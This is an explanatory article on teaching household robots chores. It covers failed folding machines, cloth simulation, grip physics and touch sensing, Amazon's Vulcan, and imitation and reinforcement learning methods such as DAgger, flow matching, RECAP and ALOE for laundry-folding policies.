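Two companies tried to sell folding machines to households before the research was ready. The Japanese company Seven Dreamers designed Laundroid to wash, dry, iron and fold clothes, then planned a simpler first version that would only fold and sort them. Geekspin's *Japanese folding laundry machine maker has gone bankrupt* (2019) gives its price as $16,000 and its folding time as up to ten minutes per shirt. At a 2018 trade show, it struggled with basic T-shirts that weren't from a carefully prepared basket, according to Engadget (2019). Seven Dreamers delayed the launch many times and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019, owing 2.25 billion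 yen (about $20 million) to 200 creditors.

Engadget attributes the failure of Laundroid's maker to investment that couldn't keep up with development costs. The Star (2019) concluded that folding a shirt was still too hard for a robot. Electronics360's *Laundry folding robot company folds* (2019) suggests that companies making laundry robots were struggling to interest consumers. That was probably a smaller problem for Laundroid, which never reached the shops, although few households would have paid $16,000 for such a slow machine.

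FoldiMate, a start-up founded in 2012, left the hardest steps to the owner, who had to take each garment from the heap and clip it into the machine. When a reporter from The Verge (2019) clipped in a T-shirt, the machine returned it neatly folded in about five seconds. It couldn't fold baby clothes or large bed linen. According to Calcalist's *Drowning in Laundry?*, the company said the machine could fold about 40 items in under four minutes. The company hoped to sell it for less than $1,000.

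FoldiMate closed in August 2021 after raising $8.3 million, according to the *FoldiMate* entry in Startupim's company database. Its reasons are less clear than Laundroid's, but manufacturing was expensive and the benefit to customers was limited. If folding a load by hand takes 20 minutes and FoldiMate took five, it would have saved about 15 minutes a load. The owner would have had to pay up to $1,000, make room for a machine slightly bigger than a washing machine, and still untangle every item.

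### Simulated cloth and real T-shirts

Simulation could give robots far more practice than any laboratory can. A computer can crumple thousands of shirts without anybody picking them up again, and it has the exact position of every sleeve. But the cloth is only an approximation. Longhini and colleagues' review describes three common ways to simulate it:

- Mass-spring models treat cloth as a mesh of weights joined by springs. They are simple to build, but the springs' settings don't correspond directly to anything one can measure in real fabric.
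- Position-based models move points directly so that they obey rules, such as staying a certain distance apart. They are fast and look convincing, but the physics may be wrong.
- Finite element models divide the fabric into small patches and calculate how each one stretches and bends. They are more accurate but need more computing power.

*Benchmarking the Sim-to-Real Gap in Cloth Manipulation* (2023) compared four widely used simulators with recordings of real cloth, and none precisely matched a fast movement. Three years later, Dadgostar and colleagues tested four modern simulators. After they adjusted each simulator to each fabric, points on the simulated cloth were still on average about 4 to 9 centimetres from where they should have been. None of the simulators reproduced how real cloth varies when the same movement is repeated. Two gave varying results from identical inputs, but they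 often varied most where real cloth varied least. Simulated fabrics can also be too similar. In the AdaFold experiment, the fixed path scored 0.41 on ten varied simulated cloths, the same as on one, whereas its scores on real fabrics differed widely.

Despite these faults, simulation can be good enough to teach a robot to fold a real T-shirt. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues, from Peking University and the robot company Galbot, released FoldNet++, which contains 120,000 simulated attempts at unfolding and folding, with six kinds of robot and 1,000 T-shirts. They wrote rules for folding that used the exact positions of the shoulders, collar and hem, then trained policies to achieve the same results from camera images alone. They also varied the cloth's friction and stiffness by up to 20 per cent and included missed grasps so the policies would learn to try again. Generating the data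 took 96 graphics cards seven days.

The best policies folded more than 90 per cent of unfamiliar real T-shirts, starting from a random heap, without any training on real shirts. Each set-up was generally tested only 10 or 15 times. In one comparison the robot succeeded in nine of ten trials, but a robot with a true success rate of 70 per cent would do at least that well in about one of every seven sets of ten trials.

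The same comparison is strong evidence that the simulated data helped. A policy trained only on 1,000 real demonstrations succeeded twice in ten attempts, even though those demonstrations used the same T-shirts as the test. When Chen and colleagues added the real demonstrations to the simulated training, the success rate fell from nine in ten to six in ten, probably because people moved differently from the simulated robots. When they added only the moments just before each grasp from the real demonstrations, the robot again succeeded nine times in ten and needed about a quarter fewer steps. At the simulation's pace of five steps a second, this would cut the time per shirt from about 125 seconds to 92.

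Grasping was also where the real robot failed most often, by repeatedly trying to grip the same spot. The simulation may be part of the cause, because its software attaches any nearby cloth to the gripper when it closes, rather than the gripper having to pinch it. Close-up views matter too. In simulation, removing the cameras on the robot's wrists reduced the success rate from 96 to 58 per cent.

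FoldNet++ covers only T-shirts and one style of folding. Chen and colleagues wrote rules for shorts within a day but have tested them only in simulation. Long sleeves need extra folds. Zips and buttons require finer finger movements, which Chen and colleagues describe as an open problem.

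## Gripping fragile and slippery things

A gripper can squeeze a T-shirt as hard as its motor allows without damaging the fabric. To wash a wine glass, a robot has to squeeze hard enough to keep from dropping it but not so hard that it breaks. Soap narrows that range of safe forces because a slippery glass needs a firmer grip.

### How hard to squeeze

Suppose a robot picks up an egg between two flat fingers, each pressing inwards with a force N. Nothing supports the egg from below, so friction has to hold it up. Friction at each finger can carry at most μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction between the finger and the shell, so the two fingers can carry at most 2μN.

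An egg of mass m weighs mg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s². If the robot also accelerates the egg upwards at a rate a, the fingers have to supply a force of m(g + a). The egg stays in the grip as long as 2μN is at least that large, so each finger must press with

N ≥ m(g + a) / (2μ)

while staying below the force that would crack the shell. For a 60-gram egg, the smallest safe force on each finger is:

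| | Held still | Lifted at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Dry shell, friction 0.5 | 0.6 newtons | 0.9 newtons |
| Soapy shell, friction 0.1 | 2.9 newtons | 4.4 newtons |

Soap makes the grip force needed to hold an egg five times greater, while lifting the egg quickly increases it by only about 50%. If the shell can withstand 5 newtons, the robot could grip every egg that hard without having to detect whether it was wet.

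That approach fails when the object is less predictable. A disposable cup might weigh 10 grams empty and 300 grams full, and buckle at anything from 5 to 10 newtons depending on where the fingers press. If the cup is full and dry, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger needs at least 2.9 newtons, so any force between 2.9 and 5 newtons is safe. If the cup might also be wet, with a coefficient of 0.2, the minimum rises to 7.4 newtons, which could buckle the cup, so no fixed force is safe in every case. The robot has to find out more about the cup, or start gently and tighten its grip when the cup begins to slip.

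The formula also leaves out twisting. A plate held by its rim tends to turn in the grip, and resisting this takes extra force. But fingers that reach underneath a bowl need very little friction to hold it.

Many industrial robots manage with a fixed force anyway. Amazon says its warehouse robot Vulcan adjusts its grip to suit each item, but *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), the engineers' own paper on the robot, gives a fixed clamping force of 80 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, this would hold up about 8 kilograms, whereas a 200-gram box needs only 2 newtons. In 100,000 attempts to put goods on shelves, the robot damaged something 244 times, and about a tenth of those cases were lightweight boxes crushed in the gripper. Hudson and colleagues think that matching the force to the item's weight would probably prevent this. The robot crushed only about two dozen boxes,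 presumably because most shop goods, unlike wine glasses in a washing-up bowl, come in packaging that can withstand squeezing.

### How people hold a wet glass

In September 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks drew on about fifty years of research into human touch in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. People estimate an object's weight by looking at what it is made of, then quickly correct their grip if they are wrong.

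The corrections depend on the skin. The hairless side of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. They include four main kinds of nerve ending:

- Merkel endings, near the surface, respond to gentle dents in the skin and help people feel shape and texture.
- Meissner endings, also near the surface, pick up the tiny vibrations that occur when an object starts to slip.
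- Pacinian endings lie deeper and detect vibrations from further away, such as those that travel along a tool.
- Ruffini endings, also deep in the skin, respond when it stretches.

Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure how far a muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling.

Meissner endings are especially useful for holding a wet glass, because people tighten their grip automatically when they feel it slip. They have to do this quickly, since a glass that comes completely loose falls about 5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second.

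Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman lighting a match with and without this information. She first took seven seconds to take a match from a box and light it. After the researchers anaesthetised her fingertips, she took about four times as long. She repeatedly failed to get a match out of the box, couldn't pick up one that had fallen on the table, and fumbled as she turned the match round in her fingers. She could still see what she was doing and had feeling in the rest of her hand.

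The film is good evidence that people normally rely on their fingertips, but weaker evidence that a robot must, because the woman had learned to handle matches with a sense of touch and had no time to learn another way. One reader of Brooks's essay argued that a machine might learn the same task from different inputs. Another mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could reach into the inside pocket of a bag and pull out the right object. The law clerk has had a lifetime to adapt, and a robot trained only on camera images also learns without touch from the start, so her case is probably a better guide than the film to what robots could achieve.

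### Grippers and jointed hands

Most robots don't have anything like a human hand. The parallel-jaw gripper has two fingers that move together and apart. Engineers developed it in the mid-1960s, and Brooks writes that it is still the dominant design. The German manufacturer Schunk sells more than 1,000 versions. The other common design is a suction cup, which works so well on parcels that companies have adapted their packaging to suit it.

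Researchers have also built many hands with jointed fingers. According to Brooks, none has been strong and durable enough for industrial use. Part of the difficulty is mechanical, since every joint needs a motor or a cable, and these must fit into a small space and survive constant knocks.

Jointed hands are also harder to train. In his 2025 post *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson observed that people controlling a robot remotely struggle to do much more with its fingers than open and close them. If recordings of these sessions contain only opening and closing, a policy trained on them is unlikely to learn anything else, however many joints the hand has.

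Simple grippers have proved more capable than Holson expected. He thought that using a key or turning a sock inside out would require a hand with many fingers. After Physical Intelligence's robots did both with pincers, he conceded he was wrong, in a passage quoted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. The robot picked the key up off a table and turned it to the right angle without putting it down. But Physical Intelligence said the gripper's shape made the sock difficult, and the policy needed about eight hours of examples. The gripper couldn't peel an orange until the company gave it a metal tool, which was against Holson's rules.

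Vulcan divides the work among special tools, so it doesn't need a versatile hand. A person filling one of Amazon's fabric shelves uses one hand to hold back the elastic bands and move the goods already there, then slides in the new item with the other. Vulcan has one arm with a hook for the bands and another with an extendable metal plank for pushing goods aside. The second arm also has two paddles that grip the new item, with small conveyor belts that feed it into the gap.

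Hudson and colleagues found that people were still faster at rearranging goods inside a compartment. Vulcan made up most of the difference by opening the bands while it collected the next item. In March 2025 it put away 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. This method suits a warehouse, where the robot repeats one job all day. A home robot would need tools for dozens of jobs, or a gripper that could hold the household's own tools.

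### How touch sensors work

One way to give a robot a sense of touch is with a camera-based sensor, which has a soft, clear pad with an opaque coating on the outside and a tiny camera behind it. When the pad presses against a fork, the coating takes on the fork's shape and the camera photographs the dents. Some pads also have a pattern of dots that move sideways when the fork pulls on them, giving early warning of a slip. These sensors provide a lot of detail, but the camera and its lights take up room inside the finger.

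Pressure-based sensors use a grid of small cells under a flexible skin. Squeezing a cell changes its electrical resistance or its capacity to store charge, and a circuit converts the change into a pressure reading. These sensors can be thin enough to cover a palm, but they usually give a coarser picture of the object, and many measure only how hard it presses, not how hard it pulls sideways.

A sturdier option is to measure force further back, at the wrist or the base of a tool. Vulcan's plank has a sensor of this kind, which measures pushes in three directions and twists around three axes without rubbing against the goods. But it measures only the combined force on the whole plank, so several light contacts can look the same as one heavy one.

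Holson told Scientific American that touch sensors are much worse than cameras, as well as more expensive and more delicate. A camera sits behind a lens, but the skin of a touch sensor has to rub against everything the robot handles, which in a kitchen would include hot pans, grease, knives and detergent. Doing all the sensing at the motors would protect the sensors, but Brooks thinks some of it has to happen in the skin that touches objects.

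Good sensors wouldn't be enough if developers train the robot by teleoperation. The person steering it usually feels little or nothing of what its fingers touch, so the recordings don't show anyone reacting to touch. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that partly solves this problem. The operator wears a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 centimetres away, so that moving the fingers in the glove also moves the robot's fingers. The robot hand records what it touches. The operator feels resistance at the joints, but the glove doesn't stimulate the fingertips.

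### Brooks's argument against learning from video

Brooks uses the evidence about human touch to argue against how some companies train humanoids, robots with roughly human bodies. Tesla and Figure, two of the best-known developers, planned to rely largely on video of people at work. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks carrying five cameras while they folded T-shirts and picked things up. Such videos show where hands go but not how hard they press. Brooks thinks robots trained this way won't become dexterous, and that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

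The obvious reply is that neural networks have succeeded elsewhere with far less guidance than experts thought necessary. Given enough examples, they learned to transcribe speech, label photographs and write fluently. Brooks accepts this but says that people had already done much of the work of getting the data into a suitable form:

- Speech recognition software typically cuts sound into pieces about 25 milliseconds long and separates the frequencies before any learning starts. Engineers developed these methods so that people could understand each other over telephone lines.
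- The image-labelling networks that succeeded in the 2010s had a structure inspired by the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.
- Language models learn from writing, which people invented to carry language across distance and time.

People have never had a good way to record touch, send it to someone else or play it back, so engineers don't know which parts of the signal a robot needs. Brooks concludes that trying to teach dexterity without this knowledge is "probably dumb" and "an expensive mistake".

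He also questions what the robots are learning. A typical policy reacts only to what the sensors detect at that moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan of smaller tasks and use touch to adjust it as they go. If so, a robot would have to learn both to plan and to adjust the plan by touch.

Brooks is right that touch lacks a history of recording, but it doesn't follow that robots need touch, because preparing the data may have made learning easier in the other cases without being essential. Language models are also an awkward example for him, since he acknowledges that they became fluent without direct experience of the world, which researchers had long expected to be necessary. Cameras might similarly provide enough indirect information about force. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who asked why it wasn't building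 humanoids.

### A key and peanut butter without touch

Brooks had cited his colleague Holson's household tasks as examples of what humanoids would have to master. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's robots completed both the key and peanut butter tasks without force sensors.

The robots had cameras on their wrists, close to the fingers. Holson told Scientific American that when a gripper closes on an object, the rubber on its fingers bends, and often the object does too. When a robot spreads peanut butter, the knife bends and the bread squashes. A policy can learn to associate these changes in the image with how hard the robot is pressing.

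A camera can measure grip force from how far the rubber fingertip compresses, much as a kitchen scale measures weight from how far its spring compresses. If the rubber compresses by 1 millimetre per newton, the smallest safe grip would compress it by 0.6 millimetres for the dry egg and 2.9 millimetres for the soapy one. A close-up camera could plausibly detect the difference. A camera-based touch sensor works on a similar principle, but its camera is inside the finger and faces out through the rubber. The distinction between seeing and touching is therefore less clear for robots than for people.

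These results refute the idea that a robot needs force sensors to use a key or spread peanut butter, but not Brooks's objection to training on videos of people. Physical Intelligence recorded its examples while people steered robots, so the cameras filmed the same rubber fingers that the policy would later control. A video of a human hand contains different clues about force, because skin and rubber bend differently. The robots also fell short of the human dexterity Brooks was writing about, because they failed too often.

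Inferring force from images also requires a clear view. When Physical Intelligence's robot washed a greasy pan, the pan and sponge were in plain sight, but a sponge inside a narrow mug or a glass under soapsuds would be hidden. When Scientific American asked Holson how a robot could find keys in a pocket, he said nobody knows yet.

The fairest way to measure how much touch helps would be to train the same policy twice on the same examples, once with touch readings and once without, and compare the results on both visible and hidden contacts. Vulcan's records allow a narrower comparison.

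### What touch adds to Vulcan

Vulcan works in crowded compartments about 30 centimetres across, where it can hardly avoid bumping into things. In Amazon Science's *How Amazon's Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions*, Aaron Parness, who leads the project, compares its method with picking up a coin from a table. He explains that a person touches the table first and then slides their fingers along until they feel the coin, rather than aiming straight for its edge.

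To make room for a new item, Vulcan pushes the plank against the goods already in the compartment with a controlled force. The software uses how far they move to estimate how much space there is and how far the goods can be compressed. Hudson and colleagues compared estimates of the available space with and without data from earlier pushes. Estimates based only on cameras were too low by 36 millimetres on average, probably because the software can't judge from a picture how far a bag of clothes will squash. Adding the push data almost eliminated the average error, but individual estimates still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 millimetres compared with 40 for cameras alone. The comparison also isn't perfectly fair, because push data existed only for compartments that a robot had filled most recently.

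Another result from the same paper suggests a compromise between Brooks and his critics. The engineers trained a model to estimate the space from pictures and product descriptions alone, using the plank's past measurements as the correct answers. On recorded data, its typical error was about 2.5 centimetres, compared with 4 for the system in use. The model made its estimates without touching anything, but it could learn only because a robot with force sensors had already touched thousands of things. Household robots might learn the same way, with a few well-equipped machines collecting force measurements and cheaper ones working mostly from images.

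Even with force sensing, Vulcan put away only 67 per cent of items when it had to push other goods aside, compared with 91 per cent when there was already a gap. Soft and thin objects caused particular trouble. In one case, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a compartment, bent downwards and fell to the floor. The toy gave way so easily that the sensors hardly registered the collision. The robot also had difficulty detecting whether it had let go of objects less than about 2 millimetres thick. Dishcloths, envelopes and empty carrier bags would presumably cause similar problems in a home.

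A separate version of Vulcan takes goods off the shelves, using a suction cup and a camera. In early 2025 it succeeded in 90.9 per cent of its attempts, but BTW Media points out that this figure excludes the many requests for which the software couldn't find a safe plan. The robot completed only about 71.5 per cent of the 6,561 requests assigned to it. People had to deal with the rest, which often meant sending the whole shelf to another workstation.

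Amazon is expanding its use of such machines. Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had more than a million robots, but only a few thousand arms that could pick up goods or parcels. Amazon expected to more than double the number of arms during 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027. In the system Hudson and colleagues studied, a person checked every item before it reached the robot and kept back anything containing liquid.

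## How robots are taught chores

Whatever gripper a household robot has, developers mostly teach it by imitation learning, which means training a policy to copy recorded human demonstrations.

### From a person's movements to a policy

Before a robot can learn to fold a T-shirt, someone has to fold shirts by teleoperation, using the robot's own arms. *HAF-VLA* (Gu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes one arrangement for a humanoid. The operator moves a pair of arms with the same joints as the robot's, and the robot's arms follow. A joystick steers the robot's legs and waist, and a motion sensor controls its head. Other teams give the operator a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers.

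A computer records the robot's camera images, its joint angles and the movement the operator commands many times a second. Each set of recorded data becomes a training example. The input is the images, the joint angles and a written instruction such as "fold the T-shirt", and the correct answer is the operator's movement. At 30 commands a second, a two-minute demonstration provides 3,600 examples.

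A network trained from scratch would also have to learn what a shirt looks like, so most developers start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text that can, for example, answer questions about a photograph. Because this model produces words, developers add a second network, often called an action expert, which uses the first network's internal representation of the scene to produce movements. The combination is called a vision-language-action model. *DeMaVLA* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the Chinese appliance maker Midea. Its vision-language part has 4.4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its action expert has 2.2 billion.

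Su and colleagues trained the whole model in two stages. They first used about 5,000 hours of demonstrations on two-armed robots, which covered folding, tidying, factory work and passing objects between hands. They then used 37 hours of folding demonstrations: 21.9 of shirts, 8.4 of skirts, 3.7 of trousers and 3 of towels. Smaller teams can skip the expensive first stage by starting from an existing model. Gu and colleagues started from Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which was designed to work in unfamiliar homes, and added 120 demonstrations of each task.

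In both stages, training adjusts the policy π to maximise the average, over all the recorded examples, of

log π(A | o)

where o is everything the robot senses together with the instruction, A is the movement the operator made, and π(A | o) is the probability that the policy would make the same movement. The policy scores well if it would probably have done what the person did. Nothing in the formula measures whether the shirt ends up folded.

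### Why small mistakes grow

Skilled operators rarely make serious mistakes when handling a shirt, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. If the robot grips a sleeve slightly too low, the cloth may hang in a way that no demonstration covered. The robot's next movement is then partly a guess, and a bad guess leaves the shirt in an even less familiar state.

A simple calculation shows how much damage this can do. Suppose a chore takes T steps, and the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as the situation is familiar. If it recovered from every mistake immediately, it would get εT steps wrong on average. Now suppose that it never recovers, so one mistake makes every later step wrong too. A mistake at the first step spoils T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most

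ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≈ εT²/2

A robot with a 0.1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step task gets an average of 0.1 steps wrong if it recovers from mistakes, and about 5 if it never recovers. Over 200 steps, the averages rise to 0.2 and about 19.

Errors grow with the square of the task's length only in the worst case. Many slips are harmless, and a towel a centimetre out of place is usually still easy to fold. But the calculation helps explain why a policy that reliably picks up single objects can still fail at laundry, where every fold starts from the result of the previous one.

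### Taking over when the robot goes wrong

The natural remedy is to record what a person would do after the robot's mistakes. In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published a systematic way to do this, called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The policy attempts the task, and an expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into. The developers add these answers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. The policy then learns from situations its own actions create, and under suitable assumptions its expected error again grows in proportion to T.

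Nobody can work out the correct angles for a dozen robot joints from a picture of a crumpled shirt, so robot developers have an expert take over the controls instead. Su and colleagues had an operator watch the robot fold and intervene when an attempt became unsafe, unstable or clearly poor. The operator returned the cloth to a workable state, then let the robot continue on its own. Only the operator's movements were added to the training data, so the new data consisted mainly of corrections for crooked cloth, failed grasps and half-finished folds.

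The team collected corrections for shirts first, then skirts, trousers and towels, and each type needed less data than the one before. Su and colleagues believe the policy was reusing what it had learned from earlier garments. That is plausible, but a towel also has a much simpler shape than a shirt, and they didn't try the garments in a different order.

In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a paid service that lets other developers upload recordings, tune the company's latest models on them and run the result over the internet. Its early partners had problems as different as an inside-out garment and an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop, but they made progress in much the same way. They collected demonstrations, trained a model, tested it on the robot and used the failures to decide what to record next. After four days, one partner,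 Almond, got a robot to smooth the edges of parts used in its own assembly. That is quick for a manufacturer, but few households would spend four days on each new chore.

### Predicting movements in chunks

Developers can also limit the growth of errors by having the policy make fewer decisions. A robot that takes 50 commands a second needs 6,000 of them for a two-minute fold. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a model that predicts 50 commands at once, a group roboticists call an action chunk. Physical Intelligence released the model in April 2026. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then looks again and predicts a new chunk. If it carries out 25 commands from each chunk, the two-minute fold takes 240 predictions.

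The disadvantage is that the robot doesn't react to new images during a chunk. Half a second without looking is fine for reaching across a table, but cloth can slip a long way in that time. *ALOE* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) adjusted the interval between predictions to the task. The robot carried out 25 commands between predictions when packing a phone into a case, which took about 0.8 seconds, but only 5 when folding laundry, which took less than 0.2 seconds.

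The joins between chunks also cause trouble. The arm keeps moving while the network computes the next chunk, so that chunk may start from a position the arm has already left. To prevent this, π0.7 and DeMaVLA are given, during training, the commands that the robot will have carried out by the time the new chunk is ready, and they learn to continue smoothly from them. Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds.

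### Turning noise into a movement

People don't all fold a shirt the same way. Suppose half the operators start by moving the gripper 10 centimetres left, to reach one sleeve, and the other half move it 10 centimetres right. A network that has to predict a single movement with the smallest squared error will predict the average, which is no movement at all. Most newer policies avoid this with a method called flow matching.

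Each training example combines a demonstrated action A with random noise e. The computer picks a number τ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

x = τA + (1 − τ)e

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated action. The network receives x, τ and the robot's observations o, and has to predict A − e, which is the direction from the noise to the action. If v is its prediction, training reduces the squared error

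‖v(x, τ, o) − (A − e)‖²

This error replaces the probability in the copying objective, which is impractical to calculate exactly for such a network.

For example, let A be 10 centimetres to the right, e be −2, and τ be 0.25. The mixture is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−2) = 1, and the correct answer is 10 − (−2) = 12. Moving the remaining three-quarters of the way adds 0.75 × 12 = 9 to the mixture, which gives 10, the value of A.

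When the robot is working, there is no demonstrated action to aim for. The computer draws fresh noise, asks the network for a direction, moves x a short way in that direction and asks again. With ten steps, the update is

x ← x + v(x, τ, o)/10

and τ rises by 0.1 each time. The value of x at τ = 1 is the movement the robot makes. In the example with the sleeves, a perfectly trained network taking small enough steps would turn any noise above zero into a move of 10 centimetres to the right, and any noise below zero into 10 centimetres to the left. The robot would reach for one sleeve or the other, and each would be equally likely.

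A real policy does this for a whole chunk at once. Yang and colleagues' robot needs 14 numbers for each of 50 commands, so the policy gradually turns 700 random numbers into a coordinated movement of two arms. Some papers, such as *PLaW-VLA* (2026), reverse τ, with noise at 1 and the action at 0, but the method is otherwise the same.

A model that takes more steps should follow the path from noise to action more accurately, but it needs longer to do so. π0.7 uses only five. When Gu and colleagues increased π0.5's steps from 10 to 30 in a box-carrying task, its average score fell from 70 to 30 per cent. They suspect this was partly because each prediction took 0.115 seconds instead of 0.075. Each score comes from only ten attempts, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

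Their own system also uses 30 steps, but divides them into three stages. It plans the legs and head first, then adds the waist, and finally the arms and hands, so that the arms don't have to make up for a badly placed body. It scored 87 per cent on the same task. When they planned the arms first, the score fell to 60 per cent.

### How well the trained policy folds

Su and colleagues tested DeMaVLA against π0, a 2024 model from Physical Intelligence, which they tuned on the same four folding tasks. They dropped each item into a basket at random. The robot had to take it out, spread it on a table and fold it within five minutes, without letting it fall to the floor.

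| Item | Successes with π0 (out of 20) | Successes with DeMaVLA (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 18 | 19 |
| Skirt | 19 | 20 |
| Trousers | 13 | 15 |
| Towel | 11 | 20 |
| All four | 61 of 80 (76 per cent) | 74 of 80 (92.5 per cent) |

Nine of DeMaVLA's 13 extra successes were with towels. The differences for the other items are small enough to be chance. DeMaVLA was slower than π0 with shirts and skirts, and its average time was slightly better only because each failure counted as five minutes. At 2 minutes 15 seconds per shirt, it was also no faster than SpeedFolding, the system from 2022. However, SpeedFolding didn't have to take the shirt out of a basket and couldn't fold trousers and skirts with the same policy.

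The two models differ in design and earlier training, and Su and colleagues list the human corrections as part of DeMaVLA's method but not of π0's. The comparison therefore can't show which of these differences mattered. A separate test is more informative about the earlier training. With identical shirt-folding data, a version that had started with 500 hours of general demonstrations succeeded 55 per cent of the time, while one that had started with 5,000 hours succeeded 100 per cent of the time, again over 20 attempts.

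π0 is also an old opponent. On a simulated set of 50 two-armed tasks with varied scenes, DeMaVLA succeeded in 87 per cent of attempts and π0 in 58 per cent, but π0.5 reached 77 per cent. Su and colleagues didn't test π0.5 on real laundry.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

A robot trained by copying learns only what human operators managed to do through the controls, and it makes no use of its own failures. Reinforcement learning addresses both problems by using the outcomes of the robot's attempts to decide which movements it should make more often.

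Physical Intelligence trained its π\*0.6 model, from November 2025, with a method called RECAP. The robot attempts a task while a person stands by to correct it, and the developers record whether each attempt succeeded. A second network, called a critic, is then trained to estimate how well an attempt is going. If the attempt is going better after a movement than the critic predicted, the movement was probably a good one.

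RECAP gives the policy these judgements as text. In Yang and colleagues' version, the computer adds "Advantage: true" to the instruction for every human correction and for the robot's movements that the critic ranks in the top tenth. All other movements get "Advantage: false". The policy learns to produce each kind of movement when given its label. When the robot is working, the label is always "true", so the policy produces the kind of movement associated with good results.

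Physical Intelligence reported that RECAP more than doubled successes per hour on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. Its tasks included folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes.

Yang and colleagues argue that such a critic can credit the wrong movements. Its records combine attempts by several versions of the policy with rescues by people. If the gripper closes on nothing and a person then saves the attempt, the record ends in success, and the critic may rate the empty grasp too highly. In one of their tests, the critic did rate empty grasps highly.

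ALOE uses a critic that rates each chunk of movement by estimating what would happen if the robot carried it out and the current policy then took over. The robot loses a point for every step it takes, which favours speed, and many more for a failure. For laundry, failures include picking up several layers at once, shaking the garment repeatedly and starting to fold before it is flat. ALOE trains two critics together and uses the lower estimate to avoid overrating movements that are rare in its training data.

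The policy then copies the recorded movements again, but the good ones count for more. The weight of each movement is

exp(advantage / 0.5)

where the advantage is how much higher the critic rates it than the current policy's typical movement. A movement rated 0.5 above typical counts about 2.7 times as much as a typical one, and a movement rated 0.5 below counts about 0.4 times as much. ALOE also limits the weights, so that no single recording can dominate.

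Yang and colleagues compared ALOE with three alternatives, all built on π0.5: plain copying of the first 50 to 150 demonstrations, DAgger, and advantage-weighted regression (AWR). AWR weights movements in the same way as ALOE but judges only the situation, not the specific movement. The researchers tested each final policy 60 times per task.

| Task | Plain copying | DAgger | AWR | ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
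| Packing a phone into a case | 5% | 43% | 65% | 80% |
| Folding laundry | 15% | 43% | 52% | 59% |
| Emptying two bins of products | 5% | 82% | 80% | 87% |
| Placing phone accessories | 10% | 55% | 80% | 95% |

ALOE's developers tested RECAP only on the phone accessories, where it raised the success rate from 10 to 70 per cent over three rounds of practice. ALOE's gain was 25 percentage points larger, but Physical Intelligence, which developed RECAP, might have got better results from it.

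ALOE's advantage was least convincing for laundry. It beat AWR by 6.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance, because each success rate, measured over 60 attempts, has a standard error of about 6 points. DAgger beat plain copying by much more, 28 points, but partly because it had more data, since every method except plain copying kept collecting recordings.

A person also watched every attempt, took over after mistakes and put the objects back afterwards, so the robot was less independent than "learning from its own attempts" suggests. The need for human takeovers did fall, from 81 per cent of the newly recorded frames to 6 per cent in the task with the phone accessories. Yang and colleagues name the reliance on human supervision as their method's main limitation. It would be especially laborious for laundry, where somebody has to crumple the shirt again after each success.

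### One model for many chores

Physical Intelligence had to tune a separate version of π\*0.6 for each task. Ai and colleagues then trained a single general model, π0.7, on recordings of those specialised versions, along with ordinary demonstrations, failed attempts and videos of people. They labelled robot recordings with the length of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. When π0.7 is working, it is told to make a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes.

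π0.7 performed about as well as the specialists on laundry, espresso and boxes without any extra tuning, and completed more of the difficult laundry items and boxes per hour. The labels were important. When Ai and colleagues added slower and messier demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts, a version with labels kept improving, whereas a version without them could get worse. Developers can therefore use recordings they would once have thrown away.

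π0.7 could also fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, though the company had no recordings of those arms doing laundry. The arms approach the cloth from a different angle, and the model switched from the tilted grip in its training data to a vertical one. It succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6 per cent when steering them. This is strong evidence that a skill can transfer from one robot to another. Because the operators were steering an awkward machine, the result doesn't show that the robot folds as well as a person does by hand.

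### What pictures and words can teach

Training on images and text helps a robot recognise objects and connect them with words, including words that nobody used in the demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model followed requests such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup" much more often than the company's earlier models.

It also helps with the order of steps. A version of π0.7 that produces text can break "clean the kitchen" into smaller instructions, such as opening the fridge door, which the movement part then carries out one at a time. Ai and colleagues used this to teach the robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task missing from their own robot recordings. A person first talked the robot through each step. The researchers then trained the text-producing version on those instructions, without having to teleoperate the robot. The robot did about as well by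 itself as it had with the person's help.

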